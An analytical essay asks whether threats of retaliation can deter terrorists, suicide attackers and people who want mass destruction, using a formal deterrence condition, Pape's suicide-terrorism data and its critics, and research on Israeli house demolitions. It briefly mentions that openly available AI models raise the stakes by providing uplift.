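# Can threats of retaliation deter attackers who want destruction or have no state?

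## What a threat of retaliation must do to prevent an attack

Deterrence means preventing an attack by persuading the would-be attacker that it will do better to hold back. Most of the theory dates from the two decades after 1945, when American strategists were working out what nuclear weapons were for, and they had states in mind. A state has cities, an army and a government that wants to survive, and an enemy can locate all of them. Terrorist groups have few of these things, and some of their members expect to die. According to a literature review, *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin 2024), scholars took up the question of deterring such groups only after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2005) gives one of the more hopeful answers, that states can probably deter many groups and their supporters,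 at least from working with the most dangerous organisations. The hardest people to deter are those whose aim is mass death. The number who could act on that aim depends on how difficult the attack is, so AI models that anyone can download and run have made the question more important.

### Punishment, denial, defence and compellence

Trager and Zagorcheva define deterrence as a threat or action that makes an adversary expect to lose more by doing something, combined with an offer, spoken or implied, of a better outcome if the adversary refrains. The threat cannot deter without the offer, because someone who expects to be bombed either way loses nothing by attacking.

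Strategists usually distinguish two ways the threat can work, using terms from Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment, or retaliatory deterrence, prevents an attack by threatening to harm something the attacker values if the attack takes place. Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by convincing the attacker that it will probably fail or achieve little. For example, a militia might call off an embassy bombing because its foreign patron fears air strikes, which is punishment, or because the embassy's new walls are too thick, which is denial.

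Governments often mix the two. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a RAND Corporation report for the Pentagon's research agency, Davis and Jenkins (2002) describe American nuclear strategy around 1980 as such a mixture. It aimed to convince Soviet leaders that they would suffer massive retaliation and would also fail to win the war by their own standard of winning.

Defence, unlike deterrence, reduces the costs and risks that remain if deterrence fails, whatever the enemy believes beforehand, a point Trager and Zagorcheva take from Snyder. A secret vaccine stockpile is pure defence. Announcing it may also make it a form of denial, because an enemy planning to spread the disease would then expect to achieve less.

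In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling treats deterrence as a way of influencing an enemy's intentions, and thinks the hardest part is communicating one's own. He contrasts deterrence, which threatens harm if the adversary acts, with compellence, which threatens harm unless it acts, for instance by withdrawing an army or halting something it has already begun. Both are forms of coercion, which leaves the choice with the enemy. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners in *Texas National Security Review*, notes that military officers dislike this idea because they think enemies are to be fought, not bargained with. But a deterrent threat does need the enemy to cooperate, however grudgingly, because by the time anyone retaliates, the threat has already failed to prevent the attack.

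### How nuclear deterrence is supposed to work

Suppose two states each have so many well-protected warheads that a surprise attack cannot destroy them all. Whoever strikes first then faces retaliation from the warheads that survive. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, said publicly that the United States could absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet target system. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Human Factor Deterrence* (1964) uses his statement to argue that deterrence takes more than missiles, because the enemy must also understand that the capability exists and decide for that reason that the risks exceed the gains. Each side knows who the other is, and neither can gain anything worth the loss of its own country, so neither attacks. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz concluded that the probability of war between nuclear rivals "approaches zero" as war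 becomes more destructive. On that view, as the chapter *Perfect Deterrence Theory* explains, accidental war becomes the gravest danger. Carrying out the threat has always looked irrational, since a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal. Strategists answered, according to Kroon's summary in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, that seriously making the threat could still be rational.

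### A condition for deterrence

Robert Jervis explains in *Deterrence and Perception* that one actor deters another by convincing it that the expected punishment outweighs the expected gain. The expected punishment depends on how severe the punishment would be and how likely it seems. Wikipedia's article *Deterrence theory* gives the usual short formula, that the loss times its probability must exceed the gain times its probability. This formula omits what the attacker can expect if it refrains, which it compares with what it expects from attacking. Refraining has its own value and sometimes its own risk, since governments do punish people who have done nothing.

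Seven quantities are enough to put the offer back in.

| Term | Meaning | State example |
|---|---|---|
| a | chance that the victim identifies the attacker | 0.9 |
| r | chance that retaliation follows once the victim has identified the attacker | 0.9 |
| f | chance of suffering punishment without having attacked | 0.01 |
| L | loss from retaliation | 1,000 |
| s | chance that the attack succeeds | 0.5 |
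| G | value of success to the attacker | 100 |
| W | value to the attacker of refraining | 10 |

Attacking is worth s·G − a·r·L to the attacker, and refraining is worth W − f·L. The threat deters when refraining is worth at least as much as attacking, which rearranges to:

(a·r − f)·L ≥ s·G − W

The left side is the punishment that attacking adds to what the attacker risks anyway, and the right side is how much more the attack offers than leaving things alone. All seven numbers are the attacker's own estimates and values, so a defender's certainty that it would retaliate has no effect if the attacker puts r at zero.

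The condition is a simplification for comparing attackers, and the numbers in the table are invented. It assumes the attacker is neutral about risk, gives deserved and undeserved punishment the same weight, and ignores whatever happens after the first exchange.

Suppose a state is considering seizing a province from a nuclear-armed neighbour. With the numbers in the table, a·r is 0.81. Subtracting f leaves 0.80, and multiplying by L gives 800 for the left side. The right side is half of 100, minus 10, which is 40. The threat deters the state because 800 is greater than 40.

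The margin is so wide that the condition would still barely hold if the state put the combined chance of identification and retaliation at 5 percent, since (0.05 − 0.01) × 1,000 is 40. A small chance of retaliation is enough when the loss would be enormous and the gain ordinary. This may help explain how nuclear deterrence could work despite so much doubt about whether a leader would really give the order.

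Other attackers disturb other terms:

- Someone who accepts death has taken his own life out of L. Someone who accepts long odds, because the cause is precious or the present unbearable, has a large G or a low W, so even a small s will do.
- A destruction-valuing adversary is an attacker for whom mass death or social collapse is itself a goal. Here G is very large and W may be negative. If the attacker is omnicidal, meaning that he wants the death of all human beings, retaliation that kills more people may please him, and L changes sign.
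- A stateless adversary, a group or individual with no territory, population or government of its own, offers little to strike. That shrinks L, and r as well if nobody can reach the members.
- An attacker who can hide lowers a. Attribution is the work of establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who carried out or sponsored an attack.

The defender's conduct affects the remaining terms of the threat, r and f. Credibility, the attacker's belief that retaliation would follow, sets r. Assurance is the promise that an adversary who refrains will escape punishment, and f rises when that promise is weak. If f reaches a·r, the left side falls to zero and no increase in severity can help. Technology mainly affects s. If an AI model gives a would-be attacker uplift, meaning a better chance of completing the task than other available help would give, the right side grows while the threat on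 the left stays the same.

### How much rationality the theory needs

Deterrence can work on attackers who do not carefully calculate the seven terms of the inequality, and few attackers do. Trager and Zagorcheva name two requirements for any deterrent threat: the adversary must understand it, and costs and benefits must sufficiently influence the adversary's decisions. A leader with poor judgement, bad information and a monstrous aim still meets both requirements if a larger or likelier loss makes him less inclined to attack. Trager and Zagorcheva cite Jervis's *Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1979) for the view that "much less than full rationality" is enough for the main lines of the theory to hold. In *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, Berejikian (2002) replaces rational choice with prospect theory, a psychological model of how people decide under risk, but still accepts that the standard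 accounts capture much of the incentives involved.

Defenders also cannot assume that a threat will deter every rational attacker. If G in the state example rises from 100 to 2,000 and nothing else changes, the right side becomes 990, which is more than 800, so a rational attacker goes ahead. A failure of deterrence is therefore poor evidence that the attacker was irrational.

### Deterrence has failed against states too

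Threats do not reliably deter even states, so comparisons between states and terrorists should not assume that they do. Jervis called deterrence theory the most important American theory of international relations, but faulted it for, among other things, lacking clear boundaries, neglecting rewards and not explaining how to change an adversary's motives. Edward Rhodes, whose review of the empirical studies Trager and Zagorcheva quote, found that conventional (non-nuclear) deterrence regularly fails, even when a state has made its commitment clear, public and defensible. In *Rationality and deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2009) consider the classical theory deficient in both logic and evidence. For example, it has trouble explaining why the Cold War was stable before the Soviet Union caught up with the United States.

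Several failures that Jervis examines came from a mistake about a single term. Japan's leaders in 1941 had no doubt that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, so r was as high as it could be. But many of them misjudged L, because they expected a limited war and then a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. Hitler in 1939 likewise expected Britain and France to declare war but doubted that they would keep fighting once Poland had fallen.

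American threats failed to deter North Vietnam because it valued reunification more than what it stood to lose. Walt Rostow, a senior American official, reasoned that Ho Chi Minh had industry to protect and was "no longer a guerilla fighter with nothing to lose", which is the standard argument for why states can be deterred. He was right that North Vietnam had something to lose, but it was willing to fight the war that Washington was threatening. American officials were therefore mistaken to put so much effort into making their threats credible, since credibility was not the problem.

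The threatened punishment can even be something the attacker wants. Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought an American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans.

From the mid-1970s, Davis and Jenkins report, American nuclear planners tried to find out what Soviet leaders themselves valued, rather than what American analysts thought they should value, and to threaten that. The targets came to include the Communist Party's apparatus of control and the leaders' deep shelters. Jervis agrees with threatening what an opponent values but doubts this application of the principle, because Soviet leaders who believed their own claims about popular support might have expected the party to rebuild itself after a war.

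### The case against deterring terrorists

After September 2001, many American officials and scholars concluded that threats of retaliation could not deter terrorists at all. The White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the fifth chapter of the 2002 National Security Strategy, declared that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy" because the enemy's tactics were wanton destruction and the targeting of innocents, its soldiers sought martyrdom, and its best protection was statelessness. The chapter described the Soviet Union, by contrast, as a cautious adversary broadly content with the status quo. It placed the leaders of "rogue states" between the two, saying that a threat of retaliation alone was "less likely to work" against leaders who would gamble with their people's lives.

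Davis and Jenkins, writing in the same year, called the concept of deterrence "both too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. They objected partly because deterrence normally offers an adversary something in return for restraint, while the United States was trying to eradicate terrorist organisations, and those organisations knew it. They still wanted to deter particular attacks and particular supporters of a group, but as part of a wider strategy of influence that ranged from co-opting people to crushing them.

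Trager and Zagorcheva sort the whole case into three claims:

1. Terrorists are irrational, so costs and benefits do not move them.
2. They value their cause above anything a state could threaten. The political scientist Robert Pape wrote that many are willing to die and therefore fear no punishment.
3. They have no return address. The phrase comes from Richard Betts, another political scientist, and means that there is no place on which retaliation can fall.

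If terrorists are irrational in this sense, the condition for deterrence does not apply to them. According to the claims about motivation and the return address, the condition does apply but is not met, because G is too large or because a, r and L are too small.

The claim that terrorists are irrational is the weakest objection to deterrence, and neither official document depends on it. The White House chapter bases its case on the enemy's aims and lack of a state, and does not call the enemy mad. Davis and Jenkins write that "terrorists are not irrational", although they add that some live in a closed world and tolerate drastic conflicts between their beliefs and obvious facts. Trager and Zagorcheva note that the claim appears more often in the popular press, but they answer it anyway because deterrence would be impossible if it were true.

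Their answer draws on research finding that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and pick the methods that serve them best. Weak groups turn to terror because they have no stronger means of advancing their cause. Pape's evidence suggests that even suicide bombing is part of organised campaigns of coercion, and that it spread because it had worked against democracies. Groups with different ideologies also trade with one another. In 2001 Colombia arrested three members of the Irish Republican Army on suspicion of teaching urban bombing to the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army. The IRA is unlikely to have taken up the cause of revolution in Colombia, so an exchange of some kind seems the better explanation.

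Davis and Jenkins report that, when planning attacks, hardened terrorists dislike operational risk, argue among themselves, revise their strategies, worry about what their supporters will think, and sometimes drop a tactic that has gone too far. An organisation may willingly sacrifice its foot soldiers and still care a great deal whether the mission succeeds. People who behave this way are sensitive to what they could gain or lose, which is all the theory requires. A newer study in Sin's list, by Wolfowicz and colleagues (2023), is consistent with this. Its title states that more arrests and convictions deter terrorism but longer sentences do not. In terms of the condition, that would mean that terrorists respond more to a and r than to added severity in L.

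Terrorists can still misjudge risk. Davis and Jenkins admit that outsiders know very little about how al-Qaeda made its decisions, but they think its leaders saw the United States as weak and discounted its likely response. The war in Afghanistan then came as a very unpleasant surprise. States make this kind of error too. If Davis and Jenkins are right, al-Qaeda in 2001 misjudged the losses it would suffer, much as Japan did in 1941.

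Nearly all of the evidence concerns organisations. Trager and Zagorcheva say that groups usually behave strategically, but that not every individual who takes part in terrorism does. A group has to recruit, raise money and settle disputes over plans, and at each of these points somebody can object that the likely losses are too great. A person acting alone has no colleagues to raise that objection, so there is less reason to assume that the prospect of losses will influence him.

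## Attackers who accept death or long odds

A terrorist who seems not to care what happens to him, and so to have nothing to fear from retaliation, may be a gambler, a martyr or an absolutist. A gambler likes risk and will take a bad bet for the chance of a big win. A martyr would rather live but will die for something he values more. An absolutist will not trade a commitment for any amount of money or safety, whether or not he is asked to die for it. One person can be all three, but a threat fails for a different reason in each case.

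Trager and Zagorcheva define a terrorist's motivation as how much he values his political goals relative to other things, such as life, liberty, property and social standing. By this definition the martyr and the absolutist are highly motivated, but the gambler may care only moderately about his goal and still attack because he enjoys long odds.

### How a taste for risk changes the threat

The condition for deterrence set out earlier assumes an attacker who is neutral about risk. For him, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. The two effects differ for an attacker who likes or dislikes risk.

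Suppose an attacker faces a 20 percent chance of losing 25 units of something he values, and the government can double either number. For someone who dislikes risk, the felt loss might be the square of the actual loss, so doubling the loss makes it feel four times as bad. For someone who likes risk, it might be the square root, so doubling the loss makes it feel only about 1.4 times as bad. The weight of each threat is the felt loss multiplied by its chance. The numbers are invented, and the weights can be compared only between threats to the same person.

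| Attitude to risk | 20% chance of losing 25 | 40% chance of losing 25 | 20% chance of losing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Dislikes risk | 125 | 250 | 500 |
| Likes risk | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Doubling the chance of retaliation doubles the weight of the threat for everyone. If the severity doubles instead, the weight quadruples for the person who dislikes risk but rises only about 40 percent for the gambler. Weinblatt (2008), in *Why the Prevention of Terrorism Requires Extraordinary Solutions*, an essay in an undergraduate journal, credits the legal scholar Steven Shavell with the point about people who dislike risk, and the gambler is the reverse case.

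The gambler's taste for risk also makes a large prize more attractive to him. Suppose an attack has a 5 percent chance of winning 100, refraining is worth 10, and no one has threatened retaliation. A risk-neutral attacker compares an expected gain of 5 with 10 and refrains. A gambler who values gains at their squares compares 500 (5 percent of 10,000) with 100 and attacks, although he has the same goal and the same estimate of his chances.

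A government facing a gambler should therefore focus first on making punishment likely, and only then on making it severe. This is a problem for nuclear deterrence, which relies on a small chance of an enormous loss. Under the square-root rule, a gambler gives a loss 1,000 times larger only about 32 times the weight. The White House's worry in 2002 about leaders who would gamble with their people's lives makes most sense if those leaders are gamblers of this kind.

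It is hard to tell from behaviour whether attackers like risk. Wolfowicz and colleagues found that arrests and convictions deter terrorism but longer sentences do not. This is what one would expect if terrorists liked risk, but also if they disliked it and gave little thought to the later years of a long sentence. A desperate person may also accept long odds without enjoying them.

### What a suicide attacker can still lose

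A suicide attacker does not expect to survive, and often uses a method that works only if he dies. Threatening to execute him adds no penalty beyond the death he has already accepted. If he believes that God rewards martyrs, he may even see his death as a gain.

An attacker who accepts death may still value his life, so lowering his chance of success can deter him. Suppose he values his life at 50 and the success of the mission at 100. If he thinks the bomb has an 80 percent chance of reaching its target, he gives up 50 for an expected 80. If new checkpoints cut the chance to 40 percent, he gives up 50 for an expected 40 and has a reason to refuse. Trager and Zagorcheva likewise argue that people who would die if success were certain may be unwilling to begin something that may not advance their cause. Weinblatt goes further and argues that a committed terrorist is sensitive only to the risk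 that the police will catch him beforehand.

Checkpoints work by denial, but to deter by punishment, a government has to threaten something that the attacker cares about and that will outlast him. His family is the obvious candidate. Some organisations pay the families of dead attackers, and Weinblatt suggests that this support may help persuade a poor recruit to volunteer. If so, a threat to make his family worse off might deter him.

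An attacker's reputation will outlast him, but governments have little control over it. A martyr wants the admiration of his own side, and an enemy's retaliation may add to it. Threatening his cause is more promising, since Trager and Zagorcheva argue that even people who would run any personal risk can fear for their political goals. Such threats work mainly on groups.

A government also rarely knows which individual to threaten. Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, reports that earlier researchers described the typical suicide attacker as a young, single, unemployed and isolated man. Later attackers included women, married people and college graduates, and ranged in age from 13 to 47. Pape concludes that identifying attackers in advance may be impossible. Any threat against attackers' families must therefore be a public rule that potential volunteers already know.

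### The people who send him

Most suicide attackers rely on someone else to recruit them, build the bomb and choose the target, and that person usually intends to survive. Weinblatt notes that leaders who preach that the mission matters more than any individual's life do not volunteer for suicide attacks themselves, and he takes this hypocrisy as a sign that self-interest can still influence them. He overstates the point when he says that such leaders never put themselves in danger, because governments hunt and kill them.

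The commanders who send suicide attackers sometimes come from the same area as the attackers. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) studied the 150 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide attacks between late 2000 and 2005. For 114 of them, the data included the location of the local commander who sent them. In 103 of those cases, the commander and the attacker came from the same district.

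Wanting to survive is not enough to make a commander deterrable. Benmelech and colleagues also found that Israel's targeted killings of militants had no clear effect on the number of suicide attacks that followed. One reason may be that Palestinian factions deliberately attacked soon after a killing. Another may be weak assurance, since a commander who expects Israel to kill him whether or not he sends another bomber gains no safety by stopping.

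### Pape's case that suicide campaigns are strategic

Pape's article is the best-known argument that the people behind suicide attacks respond to results. He tried to list every suicide attack in the world from 1980 to 2001 and counted 188. There were 31 in the 1980s, 104 in the 1990s and 53 in 2000 and 2001, although terrorist incidents of all kinds had fallen since the late 1980s. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka carried out the most, with 75 attacks. They recruited from a mostly Hindu population and had a partly Marxist ideology, so Islamic fundamentalism could not explain suicide attacks in general.

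Pape offers three kinds of evidence that suicide attacks are strategic. Nearly all the attacks came in organised campaigns rather than at random. The campaigns aimed to control territory that the group considered its homeland, usually by making foreign troops leave. Every campaign targeted a democracy, which Pape thinks terrorists regard as easier to coerce. Groups announced their demands and stopped the attacks when they had won some or all of what they demanded. Pape judges that in every case except Turkey's conflict with the Kurds, the group's cause made more gains after the group turned to suicide attacks than before.

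On this account, a suicide campaign is a form of compellence, because the group threatens further harm until the government withdraws. The group is too weak to conquer the territory, so punishing civilians is its only means of coercion. Pape borrows Schelling's phrase "the rationality of irrationality" to describe how a bomber's death helps the group by convincing the public that more attackers will come. The bomber's willingness to die is therefore useful to leaders who weigh costs and benefits.

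That makes the leaders possible targets for deterrence, but Pape does not recommend relying on retaliation. He thinks neither military offensives nor concessions alone will achieve much, and he would spend the money on border defences and other homeland security to make terrorists less confident that they can carry out attacks. The attacks kept increasing after the period his article covers. Trager and Zagorcheva count 174 between 2000 and 2003, using data from Pape's later book.

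### What Pape's data cannot show

Pape wanted to know whether foreign occupation makes suicide attacks more likely. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008), in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, object that he collected only suicide attacks. To answer his question, he would have had to compare them with other attacks. Statisticians call this problem sampling on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain.

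Pape mentions 4,155 terrorist attacks of all kinds in his period, including 188 suicide attacks. Ashworth and colleagues class 178 of the suicide attacks as responses to occupation, but Pape's data don't show how many of the other 3,967 attacks were also responses to occupation.

- If none of them were, then every attack motivated by occupation was a suicide attack, compared with only 10 of the 3,977 attacks that had other motives.
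- If all of them were, then only 178 of the 4,145 attacks motivated by occupation were suicide attacks, or about 4 percent. All ten attacks with other motives were suicide attacks, so occupation would seem to make the tactic much less likely.

Ashworth and colleagues calculate that the difference in risk could lie anywhere between −0.957 and 0.944. The same counts actually put the upper end near 0.997, which strengthens their case. They add that data on all 4,155 attacks would still leave out groups with similar grievances that never turned to terrorism. Pape replied that the criticism was wrong, and Ashworth and colleagues repeated it in a rejoinder the same year.

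Other critics question the explanation itself. In *Suicide Terrorism*, his remarks in a debate with Pape, Kramer (2005) points out that Israel had occupied Palestinian territory for decades before Palestinian suicide bombing began, so occupation alone cannot explain the timing. He thinks rivalry between groups and a "moral logic" also mattered. If he is right about rivalry, a group might welcome Israeli retaliation because it raised the group's standing over its competitors. Crenshaw, in *Explaining Suicide Terrorism*, warns that new events were making many of the general accounts out of date. She cites a count of 443 suicide attacks in Iraq between March 2003 and February 2006, more than twice the number in Pape's whole dataset.

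These objections most weaken Pape's claims about occupation and about whether suicide attacks work, since both need a comparison with groups that used other methods. They do less to weaken his observation that most of the attacks in his period belonged to organised campaigns with stated demands, because a list of suicide attacks is enough to support it. Ashworth and colleagues themselves say the data undermine stereotypes about suicide terrorists.

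### House demolitions

Israel's demolition of houses offers a more direct test, because the policy was meant to deter people who planned to die in their attacks. During the second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, the Israeli army demolished houses for two reasons. Punitive demolitions destroyed the homes of suicide attackers and of people whom Israel suspected or had convicted of involvement in violence. Precautionary demolitions cleared houses because of where they stood, regardless of what the owners had done, for instance if they were beside a road that snipers could fire on.

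Benmelech and colleagues matched records of 628 punitive house demolitions between 2000 and 2005, and 1,172 precautionary ones in 2004 and 2005, with the home districts of the 150 suicide attackers. They tested whether fewer attackers came from a district in the month after the army demolished more houses there. They compared each district with itself at different times rather than with other districts, because the most violent districts had both more attackers and more demolitions. They also adjusted for year-to-year changes across all districts.

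Each additional punitive house demolition in a district was associated with about 6 percent fewer suicide attackers from that district the following month. An increase of one standard deviation, about two houses, was associated with 11.7 percent fewer. The effect was small in absolute terms, because the average district produced roughly one attacker every seven months. It also faded within a few months, and demolitions elsewhere in the same region had no significant effect.

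Benmelech and colleagues conclude that the demolitions themselves deterred attackers, rather than merely coinciding with other army actions, such as arresting the rest of an attacker's cell. Only 20 of the 628 demolitions came immediately after an attack. The timing of the others depended largely on how long it took to identify a suspect and get legal authorisation. The estimated effect hardly changed when the researchers excluded the months in which the army had retaliated directly for an attack.

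An increase of one standard deviation in precautionary demolitions, about eight houses, was associated with 48.7 percent more suicide attackers from the district the following month. This estimate is less reliable than the one for punitive demolitions because it covers only two years, in which 28 of the 150 attackers acted. It is also statistically significant only at district level and only if Rafah is left out. Rafah is a town on the Egyptian border where the army demolished 619 houses in 2004 to clear a buffer zone. With Rafah included, the estimate is smaller and could easily be due to chance.

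The most likely reason for the difference is that only punitive demolitions depended on what somebody had done. A man who knew that his family would lose its house if he attacked, and keep it otherwise, had a reason to hold back. Precautionary demolitions punished families who had done nothing, which raised f, the chance of being punished without having attacked. They probably also created new grievances and made it less worthwhile to refrain from attacking.

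In *When Deterrence Backfires*, Freedman and Klor (2022) looked for this effect in public opinion, using 25 polls with a total of about 30,000 Palestinian respondents. They measured radicalisation by support for factions other than the relatively moderate Fatah and by opposition to peace negotiations. Opinion did not shift after punitive demolitions, but it became more radical after precautionary ones, and the districts where that happened later produced more attacks. They acknowledge that findings elsewhere differ on indiscriminate force, and that two studies found it reduced later attacks.

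The effect of punitive demolitions was local and brief, which deterrence does not easily explain. Once Israel had made demolition its general policy, a would-be attacker in any district should have expected it, whether or not the army had just demolished a house nearby. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted. They also mention work by the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and the anthropologist Scott Atran, who found that humiliation can push people towards inaction. People who passed the ruins every day may have become less willing to act because they felt humiliated, rather than because they had weighed up a threat.

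The estimates also measure the effect of demolishing one more house, not how many attacks the whole policy prevented. They cover only suicide attacks, and some militants may have switched to other methods. In the interview *Do Israeli Policies Deter Violence?*, Klor (2021) considers the overall evidence on demolitions and retaliatory attacks mixed. He and his co-authors had concluded in 2015 that terror campaigns begin and end mainly for political reasons.

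### The objection to punishing relatives

Researchers call punitive demolition "selective" because the army chose each house for its link to a particular suspect. By the study's count, 4,073 people lived in the 628 houses, or between six and seven in each, so most of the people who lost their homes were not the suspects. When the suspect was a suicide attacker, he was already dead, and the demolition punished only other people. Some houses belonged to people no court had convicted of anything.

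Human rights organisations argued before Israel's Supreme Court that the demolition policy is a war crime because it punishes innocent people for the acts of others. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying state from destroying property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israeli officials replied that demolitions fall within that exception, and the court repeatedly declined to interfere.

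Even if demolitions deter attacks, the moral objection remains that the government is using the suffering of innocent people to influence an attacker who loves them. General Udi Shani, who headed an Israeli military committee that reviewed the policy, told The New Republic that most of the security professionals wanted to continue demolitions because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers. The committee still opposed the policy, partly on moral grounds and partly because of how it looked abroad.

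### Commitments that people will not trade

Psychologists call a value sacred, whether or not it is religious, if a person refuses to trade it for any material benefit, however large. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested how people react to such trades by presenting hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required the respondent's own side to give up something that many respondents on that side held sacred, such as land, in the settlers' case. Some respondents saw only that deal, some saw it with a material benefit added, and others saw it with a symbolic concession by the enemy over one of its own sacred values.

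Among respondents who treated the issue as sacred, adding the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal, while a symbolic concession from the enemy reduced it. An ordinary bargainer would have welcomed the money. The natural explanation is that these respondents felt insulted at being offered money for a matter of principle.

The experiments tested offers rather than threats. A threat to someone's property also puts a price on his commitment, so it could cause the same anger, but that is an inference. Opposing an imaginary treaty is also different from being willing to kill. Weinblatt reports a related idea from the criminologist John Braithwaite, that a heavier threat produces both more deterrence and more defiance. Defiance is more likely to outweigh deterrence when the threat restricts a freedom that the person badly wants.

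Defiance links the two sides of the condition for deterrence, because a threat that raises the expected punishment can also raise the value of attacking. If a new threat adds 20 to the punishment an absolutist expects, but makes him so angry that attacking becomes worth 30 more to him, it makes an attack more likely. A sincere symbolic concession instead makes restraint worth more. So an offer that accompanies a threat may still influence someone whom the threat only provokes, provided the offer is not a bribe.

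A person with an absolute commitment, such as never giving up Jerusalem, can still care a great deal about when and how his side fights. The commitment does not require him to bomb a bus this week. Retaliation may affect those decisions without changing the commitment.

### Which of them a threat can still influence

Trager and Zagorcheva recommend punishing people for early steps towards an attack, when success is still far off and a smaller punishment can deter anyone who still weighs costs against gains. Suppose an organiser values a successful attack at 100. When he is starting to recruit and has a 10 percent chance of success, an expected punishment of just over 10 is enough to stop him. On the morning of the attack, when he has an 80 percent chance, the expected punishment would have to exceed 80. The September 11 plot took about five years of recruiting, raising money, getting visas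 and learning to fly. But the early stages of a plot are also the hardest to detect.

A gambler will respond mainly to punishment he thinks is likely. A martyr may respond to a threat against his family. Of these threats, that one has the best evidence behind it and is the hardest to defend morally. His commander usually has a life and a position to lose, but threatening them will influence him only if he can keep them by stopping. An absolutist may change his timing or methods, but threats to what he owns are unlikely to change his aim and may strengthen it.

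If a man recruited himself, has cut himself off from his family and expects to die, a government has nobody else to threaten. If he also cares little about what happens to his cause afterwards, he is among the attackers who would go ahead however certain and severe the retaliation.

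## Attackers for whom destruction is the goal

The attackers described so far mostly want something that has to survive the attack, such as a homeland or a family's honour, but an attacker who values destruction may want nothing to survive.

### Deterrence needs an outcome that both sides prefer

A deterrent threat works like a bargain. A state prefers peace to being attacked and retaliating. If the attacker also prefers peace to attacking and suffering retaliation, both gain by holding back. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that deterrence is impossible where the two sides' preferences are precisely opposed, because every outcome that is better for one is then worse for the other. They quote Schelling's remark that such enemies would simply "hurt and frustrate each other".

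Hatred between enemies is much more common than exactly opposed interests. Trager and Zagorcheva cite both sides' abstention from chemical weapons in the Second World War as an example of restraint during an intense conflict. Britain and Germany were trying to defeat each other, but each apparently preferred a war without gas to a war with it.

How far a group's preferences oppose a state's also depends on the state. The Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, may have had nothing to bargain about with the Peruvian government it wanted to overthrow. But the United States could have offered to stay out of that conflict, so it shared some preferences with the group. Trager and Zagorcheva class a group as undeterrable only if its preferences are precisely opposed to the state's and it would run any risk for its goals. They thought only certain parts of the al-Qaeda network met both conditions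 with respect to the United States.

Some attackers who don't fear retaliation are indifferent to it. Others want it because they think it will help their cause, and a few may want the destruction it brings.

The simplest case is an attacker who is indifferent to retaliation. If L is zero, the left side of the condition for deterrence is also zero, and he holds back only if the attack is worth no more to him than leaving things alone. With the numbers from the state example (G = 100, W = 10), he holds back only if his chance of success is 10 percent or less. Guards and locks might lower the chance that far, but threats of retaliation have no effect on him.

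### How a threat can encourage an attack

For an attacker who enjoys the destruction that retaliation causes, L is negative. Suppose it is −50 and every other number in the state example stays the same. The left side of the condition becomes (0.81 − 0.01) × −50, which is −40, and the right side is still 40. The threat fails, and making it more credible increases the appeal of attacking:

| Chance of retaliation once identified (r) | Value of attacking | Value of refraining |
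|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 72.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 90.5 | 10.5 |
| 1.0 | 95 | 10.5 |

This attacker would go ahead even without the threat. But a threat can also tempt someone to attack who otherwise wouldn't. If his chance of success is only 5 percent, an attack without retaliation is worth 5 to him, less than the 10.5 he gets by refraining. If he puts r, the chance of retaliation, at 0.9, attacking is worth 45.5, because he expects the government's response to do the killing when his own attack fails.

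In practice, L is negative only if the retaliation causes the kind of harm the attacker wants. A man who wants humanity dead gains little when the police arrest him, but bombing a city in response to his attack would cause more of the deaths he wants. A government should therefore threaten an omnicidal attacker with narrow punishment, which at worst leaves him indifferent.

Governments cannot easily send different messages to different enemies. A public threat of massive retaliation may deter a hostile state but also encourage the rare person who wants that retaliation to happen. A government may reasonably accept that risk if the hostile state is much more likely to attack than such a person.

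### Attackers who want to provoke

More often, attackers want retaliation as a means to something else. In *The Strategies of Terrorism*, Kydd and Walter define provocation as goading a government into a response that harms civilians in the group's home territory. The group wants the response to convince moderates there that the government is evil and that the group's radical goals are justified. For years, Spain responded to attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA by repressing the wider Basque community, which turned many Basques against the government even if they did not condone the attacks.

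Kydd and Walter argue that provocation works only against governments capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the people the group claims to represent, and one that would never punish indiscriminately cannot be provoked.

They think democracies may be especially vulnerable, because voters want to see action and cannot see the most precise measures, such as infiltrating cells and sharing intelligence. They also think al-Qaeda understood in 2001 that the United States would be easy to provoke. Osama bin Laden boasted in 2004 of how easy it had been, but he had an obvious motive to claim afterwards that he had planned the American response. Even if al-Qaeda's leaders did want a clumsy American response, they may have misjudged how much it would harm them, as Davis and Jenkins thought.

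A provoker is easier to deter than someone who values destruction for its own sake, because the provoker values only one kind of retaliation. Suppose indiscriminate bombing is a gain of 50 for a group because it brings in recruits, while the capture of its leaders is a loss of 200. With the other numbers unchanged, the left side of the condition is −40 for a threat of bombing and 160 for a threat of capture. The threat of capture deters, provided the group believes the government will stick to it under pressure from voters.

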